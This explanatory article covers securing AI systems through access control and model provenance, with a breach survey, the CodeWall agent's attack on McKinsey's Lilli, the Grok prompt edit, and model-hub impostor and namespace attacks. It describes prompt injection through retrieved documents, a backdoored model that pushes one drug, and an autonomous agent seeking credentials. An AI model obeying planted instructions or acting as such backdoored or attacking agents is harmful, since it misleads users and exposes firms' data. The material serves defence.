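# Securing AI systems through data access control and model provenance

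## What has to be protected in an AI system, and from whom

AI security is the part of information security that deals with systems built around a machine-learning model, such as chatbots, document assistants, coding tools, and programs that act on a person's behalf. Much of it relies on two practices. Data access control means deciding which people and programs may read or change which data, and enforcing those decisions. Model provenance is the record of who made a model, what they made it from, how they made it, and what anyone has changed since.

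Banks and hospitals have restricted access to their records for decades, and software firms have long tried to track the code they install. Language models make both jobs harder, because a model blends text from many sources into one answer, and because the model itself consists of numbers that nobody can check by reading.

### One request through a company assistant

Suppose an engineering firm runs an assistant for its staff. An employee in purchasing asks it when the firm's contract with the Lisbon supplier ends, and asks it to put a reminder in their calendar.

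The question goes first to the application, an ordinary program on the firm's servers that shows the chat window and tracks who has signed in. The application assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, standing instructions that the firm wrote and employees normally never see, and adds the question below. Then it searches the firm's files for passages about the Lisbon supplier and pastes the best matches into the same text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents at question time and giving them to the model as context. This lets a model answer questions about a contract that the model's developers never saw.

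A language model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of them. To produce an answer, a server converts the input text to numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights came from training, in which a developer started with roughly random numbers and adjusted them, using an enormous collection of text, until the calculation became good at predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, such as the firm's past letters to suppliers. Few firms train a model from scratch. Some instead rent one and send each request to a vendor's servers through an API, a defined way for one program to call another. Others download the weights from a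 model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets.

Setting the reminder takes one more step because a model can only output text. The model outputs a line in an agreed format that names a tool ("create calendar entry") and a date, and the application carries out the call. A model connected to tools is called an agent. Finally, the application logs the question, the retrieved passages, the answer and the tool call so that engineers can trace faults.

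The model did not check whether this employee may see the Lisbon contract, and it had no means of doing so. Everything in the text it received was equally available to it. Access control depended on the application and on the account it used to search the files. The text also has no firm boundary between instructions and reference material, so a sentence inside a retrieved contract can work as a command (prompt injection). Parts of the contract are now in the log as well as in the original folder. If the firm later fine-tunes a model on its logs, traces of the contract may end up in the weights, where the folder's permissions no longer apply.

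### The vocabulary of security

Security engineers usually divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The contract is confidential if only the people meant to read it can. The contract, the system prompt and the weights have integrity if nobody has altered them without permission. The assistant is available if it works when staff need it. Integrity deserves more attention in an AI system than it often gets elsewhere, because nobody notices a few thousand changed weights among billions, whereas a person who knows a contract may notice a changed clause.

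Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorization determines what that user may do. The purchasing employee may have signed in with a password and a code from a phone (multifactor authentication), so the firm can be fairly sure who she is. But if the application then searches the files with an administrator's account, her identity has no effect on the results, because the application hasn't checked which files she is authorized to see. A common way to organise authorization is role-based access, which attaches permissions to a job, such as purchasing clerk, and grants them to whoever holds it.

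Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. A reminder tool, for example, needs to add an entry to one calendar but doesn't need to read everybody's. The rule limits what an attacker gets after breaking in, though it doesn't prevent the break-in. It takes more work than granting broad permissions, because somebody has to work out what each task needs and revise the list as tasks change.

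The firm can check files in a different way, by comparing digests. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character digest whether the file holds one page or a hundred gigabytes of weights, and changing a single bit gives a completely different digest. If the firm downloads a model and its digest matches the one the developer published, the firm has the developer's exact file. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published digest, so that they still match.

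A digital signature lets a firm check that a model file is the one its developer signed. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. A program combines the private key with the file's digest to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature was made with the private key and fits exactly this file. The firm still needs a reliable way to confirm whose public key it has, and anyone who steals the private key can sign any file as the developer. A signature also doesn't make a file safe. If somebody tampered with the training data and the developer never noticed, the developer will sign the damaged model and the signature will be valid.

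### Two families of failure

In the first family, somebody reads or changes data they should not have access to. For example, suppose the human resources department saves a spreadsheet of planned redundancies in a folder with the wrong settings, and the assistant indexes the folder overnight. The next morning, an engineer asks whether any changes are coming in his department, and the assistant gives him a list of names. This happened without a break-in because the application had permission to read the spreadsheet, the engineer had permission to use the application, and no step checked whether the engineer was allowed to read the spreadsheet.

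In the second case, the organisation runs a model whose origin it never checked. A developer at a clinic downloads a model whose name looks like that of a well-known laboratory's release. It does well on the clinic's test questions, so the clinic starts using it without recording who uploaded it or comparing its digest with the laboratory's. The uploader had fine-tuned the real model to recommend one company's drug whenever a certain symptom comes up. Hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger is called a backdoor.

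Neither access control nor model provenance prevents the failures the other is meant for. Flawless permissions on every patient record would not have stopped the clinic from giving out the bad advice, and the redundancy list would still have leaked if the engineering firm had trained its own model and kept a complete record of every step. The two do overlap at one point, the folder where a firm keeps its weights. If too many people can overwrite it, the firm's record of where the model came from is no longer evidence of what it is running.

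### Who the attackers are

Attackers differ mainly in what they can reach at the start. An outsider has no account, so he has to steal a login, trick someone into revealing one, or find a server left open to the internet by mistake. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), which summarises an IBM breach survey, attackers used phone calls or text messages to trick people in 17% of attacks, and posed as help-desk staff or used similar deceptions in 13%. Once an outsider logs in with stolen credentials, software cannot distinguish him from the employee they belong to.

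An insider already has an account and a reason to use it. Authentication does not stop her, so the defence depends on authorization, least privilege and logs. An AI assistant makes her work easier because she no longer needs to know which folder to look in. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the previous edition of the survey, malicious insiders caused the most expensive breaches, at an average of $4.92 million.

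Suppliers include the model's developer, the cloud provider, and the author of every plug-in the firm connects. A supplier may be hostile or may itself have been hacked, and the customer usually cannot tell which. In IBM's 2025 sample, which covers all kinds of breaches and not only those involving AI, 15% began with a compromised vendor or supplier, second only to phishing at 16%. These breaches also took the longest to find and contain, 267 days on average.

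The last attacker is the author of a document that the model reads, a type of attacker that hardly exists outside AI systems. He needs no login or malicious software. He sends an invoice, a job application or an email containing a few instructions to the assistant, and waits for the system to retrieve it. If the model follows those instructions, he can use it to do anything the assistant has permission to do, which may be much more than any one employee can.

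Many breaches involve no attacker. IBM attributed 26% of breaches in 2025 to human error and 23% to IT failure. The redundancy spreadsheet would be one of these cases, at least until a malicious colleague discovered that asking the question reveals it.

### IBM's survey of breached organisations

For IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report, the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had all suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM paid for the study, analysed the results and published them. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly one in five had a breach involving an attack on an AI model or application, and that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the share with an AI-related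 breach as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. These percentages imply that about 126 organisations had an AI-related breach and about 116 of them lacked proper controls.

The two most common causes of incidents in IBM (2026) were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each. IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source and vendor models, and concludes that the choice of model matters less than how a firm manages it. That may well be right, but the comparison is a weak test of whether provenance matters, because a firm can check an open-source model carefully and take a vendor's on trust. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade publication's close reading of the survey, adds that costs do not divide so neatly between the model and its management. The most expensive incidents were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs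 training data from a model's answers ($6.07 million on average), and prompt injection ($5.89 million). Incidents involving malicious models averaged $4.94 million, less than cloud misconfigurations ($5.25 million) but more than compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins ($4.37 million).

The 92% figure does not by itself prove that missing access controls cause AI breaches, because organisations without an AI breach may have lacked the same controls just as often. In that case, the figure would show only that such controls are rare. The survey does allow a rough comparison. Only 40% of all 602 organisations applied access controls to AI models and data, so about 60% did not.

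If both questions measured the same thing, about 361 of the 602 organisations (60%) would lack controls. Of these, 116 had an AI breach, which would leave 245 among the 476 organisations that did not. Lacking controls would then be strongly associated with AI breaches, since 92% of organisations with a breach lacked them, compared with 51% of those without.

The two questions differ, though. The 92% concerns "proper" controls, which ComplexDiscovery explains as role-based access and multifactor authentication on the models themselves, while the 40% concerns any access controls on models and data. A company that protects its assistant with one shared password could count as having controls under the second question but lacking proper ones under the first. Some of the gap between 92% and 51% must therefore come from the stricter standard, but nothing published shows how much.

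IBM has worded this finding imprecisely before. When IBM (2025) announced the previous year's equivalent, 97%, the headline described organisations "lacking proper AI access controls", but the text made the stronger claim of their "not having AI access controls in place". The fall from 97% to 92% also means little, because each edition draws a new sample and the 2025 figure was based on fewer than 80 organisations.

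Other distortions make the association look stronger or weaker than it is. People who have just dealt with an AI breach have a reason to judge their controls improper, which pushes up the 92%. Organisations that barely use AI have little to control and little to breach, so they probably raise the 60%, which would make the association look weaker. In 2025, 8% of organisations were unsure whether they belonged in the AI group. Firms with poor controls may also keep poor logs and miss breaches that better-run firms would catch.

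A more serious limit is that every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind, so the 21% is a share of breached organisations, not the chance that a company using AI will have an AI breach. To estimate what access controls do, researchers would need to ask comparable firms with and without breaches the same question, in the same words, preferably before the breaches happened. IBM acknowledges in its notes on the 2025 edition that the sample was not statistical, that nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part were different, and that the selection leaned towards those with mature security programmes. ComplexDiscovery reports the same limits for 2026.

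IBM also sells products for managing identities and access, and its article on the 2026 findings ends with links to its data-security products. This commercial interest is a reason to treat IBM's causal claims with care, though not to doubt its counts. For example, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes a passage in which IBM's researchers call the result of weak identity controls "predictable". The finding on access restrictions does not depend on such claims. Most of these organisations told an interviewer that they did not restrict access to their AI models and data, and the sample probably leaned towards the better prepared.

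## Listing the assets and who can read or change them

A firm can only restrict access to assets it knows it has, so securing an AI system starts with a table of them. Each row is an asset, meaning anything an attacker might want to read or change. The columns record who can read it, who can change it, through which interface, and what would happen if someone read or changed it improperly. An interface is any route to the asset, such as a web page, an API, a shared folder or a database login. An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, so it helps fill in the rows, but it leaves out the permissions.

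Some of the assets are peculiar to AI. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a larger model, and many firms store the result of fine-tuning this way. The retrieval index is a searchable copy of the firm's documents, cut into passages called chunks. Tool credentials are the keys and passwords with which the application calls a calendar or a mail server. An evaluation set is a collection of test questions with known good answers. A first draft for the engineering firm's assistant might look like this:

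| Asset | Who can read it | Who can change it | Interface | What follows if either goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (old letters to suppliers) | Two data engineers | Anyone who can save a letter in the source folder | Shared folder | A reader sees private terms; an altered letter teaches the model something false |
| Weights | Model server, platform team | Platform team | File storage | A thief can run the model and search it for memorised text; a swapped file affects every answer |
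| Adapters | Model server, platform team | Platform team, data engineers | File storage | As for the weights, with a much smaller file to copy or swap |
| System prompt | Application, developers | Three developers | Configuration database | A reader learns the assistant's rules; an edit affects every answer |
| Retrieval index | Application's search account | Anyone who can edit an indexed document | Search service, nightly indexing job | A reader sees documents closed to him; a planted passage affects every answer that uses it |
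| Chat logs | Support engineers | Logging service; every user adds to them by typing | Logging database | A reader learns what staff asked and what the contracts contain; deletions hide an attack |
| Tool credentials | Application, administrators | Administrators | Password vault | A reader can act as the assistant in other systems; an edit can cut the assistant off |
| Evaluation sets | Data engineers | Data engineers | Code repository | A supplier who sees the questions can tune a model to pass; altered answers let a bad model through |

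Chat logs are easy to leave off the list of assets because they pile up as a by-product. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that a researcher found three databases from Sears Home Services' AI chat and voice agents open to anyone, with no password or encryption. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, some of which had kept running after the call and picked up household noise. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that a weak password let two researchers into the back end at Paradox.ai, which supplies the hiring chatbot that McDonald's franchisees use.

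Credentials matter because they give access to other systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its Amazon cloud credentials, but that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

### Why write access has its own column

Reading the engineering firm's system prompt reveals how the assistant works, which rarely causes serious harm. But someone who can edit the prompt might add a line telling the model to give a fraudulent account number whenever a user asks where to pay a supplier. Every employee who asked would then get that number from the firm's own tool, even though the weights, code and contracts were unchanged.

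An edit to the retrieval index affects fewer answers, because only some questions retrieve the edited passage, but far more people can make one. If the index includes a staff wiki, every employee can change it. If it includes the invoices inbox, anyone who knows the address can change it by sending an email. Milliman, a consultancy, reproduces a list of agent risks that has a separate category for corrupting this kind of stored context to bias later answers.

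Write access to one asset can also give someone influence over another. If the firm fine-tunes its model on chat logs, everyone who can type a question has some influence on the weights, so the "who can change it" cell for the weights must include them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, makes identifying, tracking and protecting assets one of its thirteen principles. According to AI News, the standard requires an inventory that covers how assets depend on and connect to one another.

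In the best-known case of a changed prompt, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then made remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reprints, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or explain how they got round the review, and nobody has disclosed a break-in. The company had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

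Before the incident, someone at xAI filling in the table from company policy would have written that "developers, after review" could change the prompt, when the accurate entry was "anyone who can edit the live prompt directly". xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from making unreviewed edits, set up a monitoring team, and publish its prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders read the approved text, but they can't tell whether the servers are running it.

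The application can make that comparison automatically. Each time it loads the prompt, it computes the prompt's digest and compares it with that of the last reviewed version, which the firm stores where the prompt's editors cannot change it. If the two differ, the application raises an alarm and uses the reviewed version instead. This catches subtle edits as well as blatant ones, whereas users noticed the edit to Grok's prompt because it was so blatant. The check fails if the attacker can also alter the application or the stored digest, and it does not protect against a bad prompt that a reviewer approved.

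### The test of McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. More than 40,000 staff can use it to search the firm's research and work on client projects. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, attacked Lilli with no login or inside knowledge. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published nine days later, claims that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database, which staff were using.

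The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints. An endpoint is an address where an application accepts one kind of request, such as "save this search". Most of Lilli's endpoints required a login, but 22 did not.

One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the database. Applications send commands to such databases in a language called SQL, and in an SQL injection an attacker gets their own text executed as part of a command. The usual defence is to send the user's text separately, so that the database treats it only as data. Lilli did this with the search text. But the request arrived in JSON, a format that pairs each value with a field name, as in `{"query": "Lisbon supplier"}`, and Lilli copied the field name straight into the SQL. An attacker could therefore add to the command by replacing `query` with a fragment of SQL. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More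 Like an API Security Failure* that the usual defence doesn't cover table and column names. An application has to compare those with a fixed list of permitted names.

The database's error messages repeated the field names back, and the agent learned a little more from each one about the query it was trying to alter. After fifteen attempts it was receiving live data. It then combined the injection with another flaw, broken object-level authorization, in which an application returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking whether that person may see it. This let the agent read individual employees' search histories.

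By CodeWall's count, the agent could reach 3.68 million document chunks, 728,000 files, 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall also found Lilli's system prompts in the same database and concluded that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request.

An accurate table would have exposed most of these faults before the agent did:

| Fault, as CodeWall reports it | Cell that would have exposed it | Accurate entry |
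|---|---|---|
| 22 endpoints needed no login | Interface, for each asset behind them | "Public web address, no login" |
| Employees' search histories were open to others | Who can read it, chat logs | "Anyone who supplies an employee's identifier" |
| The search function could reach the document chunks | Who can read it, retrieval index | "The search-saving endpoint's database account" |
| The search function could rewrite prompts | Who can change it, system prompts | "The search-saving endpoint's database account" |
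| Field names went straight into SQL | None | A code review or a targeted test has to find this |

A table based on written policy would have missed all of them, because nearly every cell would have read "staff, after signing in". The entries have to come from the running system. A tester calls every endpoint without a login, then signs in as one employee and requests another's records. An administrator queries the database to see which accounts hold which permissions. The first test takes little effort where documentation already lists the endpoints, as it did at McKinsey.

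The injection flaw was harder to find. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years, and that a widely used scanner also missed it when he tried it. The table is useful even against flaws that nobody has found. If the account that saved searches had only been able to add rows to the search history, the same injection could not have changed a prompt. D'Angelo points out that the way in was an ordinary software fault, and that the AI system made it worse because its prompts and retrieval settings were stored as rows in a database reachable through the fault.

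### What the public record supports

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it fixed it within hours. In a statement quoted by the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, it added that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, "identified no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorised party. CodeWall's timeline also shows a quick fix, as CodeWall sent its warning on 1 March and McKinsey had closed all the open endpoints by the next day.

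CodeWall is the main source for the rest, and it published neither the requests its agent sent nor any screenshots. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the vulnerability credible but complains that CodeWall doesn't clearly distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it took. CodeWall's large numbers seem mostly to describe what the agent could have reached, while McKinsey's statement concerns access to client data, so they could both be accurate. A finding of "no evidence" of access is also only as reliable as the logs behind it, and McKinsey's statement gives no details about them.

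Some of the numbers are less certain than others. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the 728,000 files sat in separate storage and were "never at risk", which would mean that the agent saw only a list of names. CodeWall, however, mentions direct download links. Wharton and others repeat a figure of 95 writable system prompts, which goes slightly beyond CodeWall's post. CodeWall counts 95 "configs" under a heading that covers both prompts and model settings, and separately claims that prompts could be rewritten. It does not report having changed a prompt.

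The count of 46.5 million chat messages also needs explaining. CodeWall puts Lilli's traffic at more than 500,000 prompts a month. With one answer to each prompt, that makes about a million messages a month, so 46.5 million would take nearly four years. Lilli launched only in 2023, so either traffic was well above 500,000 prompts a month or the total includes other kinds of message.

The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that CodeWall had an obvious interest in an impressive result. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended the post before it was published. If so, CodeWall is unlikely to have invented its findings outright, though this also rests on Price's word. Kiledjian also doubts CodeWall's statement that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", because a database can record every edit if its owner has turned on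 logging.

### Ranking the rows

A firm can't fix access to every asset at once, so it ranks the risks by harm and exposure. Harm depends on what the wrong person could do, how many people it would affect and how long it would go unnoticed. Exposure depends on how many people and programs can reach the asset and whether they need a login. Reading and changing need separate ranks because reading a system prompt with no secrets in it may do trivial harm, while changing it may do severe harm.

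Microsoft's guidance on assessing the security of AI systems defines five severity levels. The highest, critical, covers models that take in legally regulated data such as health records, that support infrastructure such as water or power, or whose failure could injure someone. The lowest, informational, covers models outside production and unclassified data from a vetted source. The levels overlap, with sensitive personal data listed under both critical and high, so a team still has to use its own judgement.

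Microsoft also gives a sample rating of attacks as a starting point. It rates poisoning, the planting of harmful data, as high impact but low likelihood. That likelihood seems reasonable for a closed set of training data but is much too low for a retrieval index that includes a wiki or a public inbox, where an attacker can plant a passage with one edit or email.

On Lilli, the cell for changing system prompts would rank first if CodeWall's account is right, because the harm extends to the whole firm and the route was open to the internet. An evaluation set that only two engineers can open would rank near the bottom. Detailed scoring isn't worth much argument, but an organization should close off any asset mistakenly left open to outsiders without a login before it ranks the rest.

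### Unapproved tools

The table covers only the systems known to the people who compile it. An employee may paste a contract into a chatbot through a personal account, or connect a note-taking program to her work calendar. A software supplier may add an AI feature to a product the firm has used for years. Security staff call unapproved tools like these shadow AI. Each one creates assets that belong in the table, usually a chat log on another company's servers and often a credential.

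Agents are the more serious case because they keep their access after the employee closes the window. Collins (2026) reports in *It's 100 percent a national security threat* that an Accenture contractor linked an AI agent to a secure Pentagon network, and that data then went to a website considered high-risk.

Ordinary records help find the AI tools a company uses. Network logs show which computers contact AI vendors. The company's sign-in system can list the outside applications that employees have allowed to read their mail or files, which is often the quickest way to find an agent. Expense claims show subscriptions, and a search of the company's code finds keys for model APIs.

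All of these have gaps. Network logs miss a personal phone on a mobile connection, and they may also miss an AI feature inside approved software, because its traffic goes to the same supplier as before. To find those features, the firm has to read release notes and ask suppliers. NIST, the US standards agency, urges organisations in a preliminary draft to include embedded AI features and their permissions in their inventories, according to Farmer and Abutouq, writing for the law firm Wilson Elser. For personal accounts, the firm mostly depends on employees telling it, and they are more likely to do so if they expect to be offered an approved alternative rather than reprimanded.

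### When to redo the table

Microsoft suggests repeating its assessment "annually or bi-annually". A table can be wrong much sooner, since a developer can add an endpoint that requires no login in an afternoon. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* explains that, under the European standard, organisations should treat a major update as a significant change to the system and reassess its security then. A firm should therefore recheck the affected rows whenever it changes the model, adds a source to the index, connects a tool or moves the prompts.

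Software can recheck some cells every night by calling each endpoint without a login and comparing the database's permissions with the previous day's. People still need to review the column on consequences and search for unapproved tools. A yearly review is a reasonable minimum for both, if the reviewers test the entries again. Lilli had been in use for more than two years when CodeWall's agent accessed it, so two annual reviews could have copied the entry "staff, after signing in" without testing it.

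## Checking where a model comes from

The asset table records who inside a firm can change its weights. If the weights came from a model hub, the publisher, the hub's staff, or anyone who broke into their accounts could have changed them before the firm downloaded them. The firm can't control that stage, but before it runs the model, it can check that its files exactly match those released by a publisher it trusts.

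### The check in seven steps

Consider again the clinic that downloaded a model whose name looked like a well-known laboratory's. Call the laboratory Halden. A full check of Halden's model would go like this:

1. Choose the publisher. Someone at the clinic finds the model through Halden's own website, not through the hub's search box, and writes down Halden's exact account name and the identity with which it signs its releases.
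2. Pin an exact revision. A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, a folder with a history of saved changes, and each saved change (a commit) has its own long identifier. The clinic requests one identifier, not "the latest version", so later edits don't reach it unnoticed.
3. Download the files into a separate folder and leave them unopened, because loading some formats can run code hidden in the file.
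4. Recompute the digest of every file and compare it with the publisher's signed list.
5. Verify the signature on that list.
6. Compare the signer with the identity from step 1.
7. Record the revision, the digests, the signer, the date and the person who approved the model.

A single command can run steps 4 to 6, and their order matters little as long as all three succeed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), puts the signer's identity first, since a valid signature from a stranger gives the clinic no reason to trust the model.

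A verification result holds only until somebody overwrites the model's files, so CoSAI recommends verifying them right after the download and ideally again just before the server loads the model into memory. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also recommends verification when a publisher uploads a model to a hub and when a developer uses it as the starting point for another model.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

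*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a common format for model signatures. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security firm HiddenLayer and others developed the format, which works for any type of model file.

A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces and turns them into numbers. If Halden signed each file separately, an attacker could combine an old tokenizer with new weights, and every signature would still be valid. OMS avoids this by signing the whole set with one signature.

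The publisher's program computes a digest for each file and writes the digests into a list called the manifest. Computing separate digests lets several processors work at once. If each processor hashes one gigabyte a second, a 131-gigabyte model takes over two minutes on one processor and about half a minute on four, if the work divides evenly. The program can also hash portions of extremely large files separately. It then puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, because even one extra space would change the manifest's digest.

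Next, the program writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, an established format for claims about software. A statement has a subject, which is the thing it describes, and a predicate, which contains the claim. OMS uses the statement to link each file to its digest. A later version could add a description of the training data without changing the rest.

The program signs the statement and puts it in a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) with the signature and a label for the statement's format. It then adds whatever others need to verify the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a "Sigstore bundle". The bundle is a separate file, so developers don't have to change any model format.

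The clinic's program checks the signature, reads the expected digests from the manifest, recomputes the digests of the files on its own disk and compares the two sets.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

OMS lets the publisher choose the key. Traditionally, a company keeps one private key for years and publishes a certificate, a signed statement that links the matching public key to the company's name. If a thief copies the private key, the danger lasts until someone notices and every customer stops trusting the key.

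Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, removes the need to store a signing key. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues describe how it works in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. The signer, either a person or an automated training program, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a token that confirms the login. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate for that identity. The signer then signs the model, and Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a public log whose existing entries can't be changed.

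According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. It has usually expired by the time the clinic downloads the files. The clinic can still verify the signature because the publisher supplies proof of the log entry, which shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

The log doesn't prevent a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name, although Sigstore claims it does. An insider who can run the company's training program can still get a certificate, and the company finds out only if somebody monitors the log for the company's identity. An outsider who takes over the signer's GitHub account can do the same. The company is still better off than if a key had been stolen, because it can recover the account and then read in the log what the attacker signed.

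Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners and found that Sigstore made keys easier to manage, but that privacy concerns and the difficulty of integrating it with existing systems held back adoption. Sigstore's public log shows who signed something and when, which a company with an unannounced model may want to hide. OMS also works with a private Sigstore service. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, and 13 of the 17 worked at organisations that used Sigstore, so the group probably views it more favourably than security staff in general.

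### Three attacks on a model in three files

Suppose Halden's model consists of `weights.safetensors`, `config.json` and `tokenizer.json`. Halden has signed the manifest, which lists the files' digests as 7c1e, 04ba and e92d (shortened here to four characters).

Suppose an intruder at the hub changes one byte of the weights. The clinic's program computes the file's hash as b350, but the manifest lists 7c1e, so the program stops. The intruder could change the manifest to list b350, but then Halden's signature would no longer match it, and the intruder can't sign the altered manifest as Halden.

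On his second try, the attacker leaves the three files unchanged and adds a fourth, `helper.py`, hoping that someone runs it. The three digests match and the signature is valid, so a program that checks only the files listed in the manifest would approve the folder. To catch the addition, the program must also reject any file in the folder that the manifest doesn't list. CoSAI notes that a user may want to verify only some of the files, for example when a hub offers the same model in several formats. This is safe if the user moves only the verified files to the folder from which the server loads the model.

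The third attacker leaves Halden's repository alone and registers the account `halden-labs`. He uploads his own altered model with his own manifest and signs it with his own Sigstore identity. The digests match, there are no extra files, and the signature is valid because he signed the model himself.

| Attack | Digests match the manifest | Signature fits the manifest | Folder has no extra files | Signer is the expected one |
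|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte changed | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One byte changed, manifest edited to match | Yes | **No** | Yes | Cannot be established |
| One file added | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Impostor signs his own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Only step 6 catches the impostor, and only if the clinic wrote down Halden's identity beforehand. The OMS command that checks a Sigstore signature takes the expected identity and the login service as inputs. A script that copied the expected identity from the model's download page would accept the impostor's signature, because he wrote that page.

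### Popular repositories and familiar names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text, under the name `openai/privacy-filter`. Early in May a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` appeared with a nearly identical description. Its instructions included running a script, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it.

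That is nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) announced the discovery on 7 May, and its first version called the downloads "likely artificially inflated". Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as almost certain of this. The count therefore can't tell us how many people ran the malware. Companies shouldn't treat popularity or a familiar description as evidence of a model's origin, because an attacker can probably fake downloads and likes and can certainly copy a description. Anyone who had started from OpenAI's own announcement and compared the account names would have seen that they differed.

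A digest covers the files that the clinic downloads, but not anything those files download later. The script read the address of its next command from a public website, so the attackers could switch to different malware without editing the repository, and every digest would have stayed the same.

A model's name does not guarantee where the model comes from. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account's name. A stranger could then upload a different model at the old address, and programs that requested the old model by name would receive the new one.

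If the publisher deletes its models, the programs that use them fail, and somebody has a reason to investigate. A takeover is harder to notice after a company has moved its models to a new account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody updates the code. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the redirect ends and the attacker's model replaces the real one.

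Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI still offered several Hugging Face models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model with a hidden program that connected back to them, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave them access to the container running the model, an isolated environment with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. They got a similar result on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing publishers and blocking their deployment.

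Pinning a model to a specific commit stops this attack, because the attacker's repository lacks that commit and the download fails. Checking the signer also stops it, because registering a name on the hub doesn't give the attacker the old publisher's login at Google or GitHub. To find names at risk, a firm can request every model named in its code and look for errors and redirects.

### What signers claim, and what a valid signature leaves unproved

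CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a publisher can sign. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. A provenance claim states how the publisher made the model and from which inputs, such as a parent model and a dataset. A property claim describes a quality of the model, such as its score on a medical test. Each claim is an attestation that identifies whoever makes it, so an independent laboratory could sign the test score while Halden signs the rest.

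The paper also describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, an organisation treats the model as a sealed package and signs its contents. At level 2, it links the signatures of related models and datasets, so a customer can trace a model back to its sources. At level 3, publishers sign structured records of training, tests and compliance, and the customer's software accepts or rejects models by applying written rules to those records. The clinic might accept only models that come from four named publishers and have a signed test result.

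At first OMS covered only integrity. Support for signed provenance was still planned when CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, and Maruseac and colleagues also list training data sources among the details they hope to add. The CoSAI paper recommends OMS over its rivals, but several of the people behind OMS also worked on that paper, so the recommendation isn't independent.

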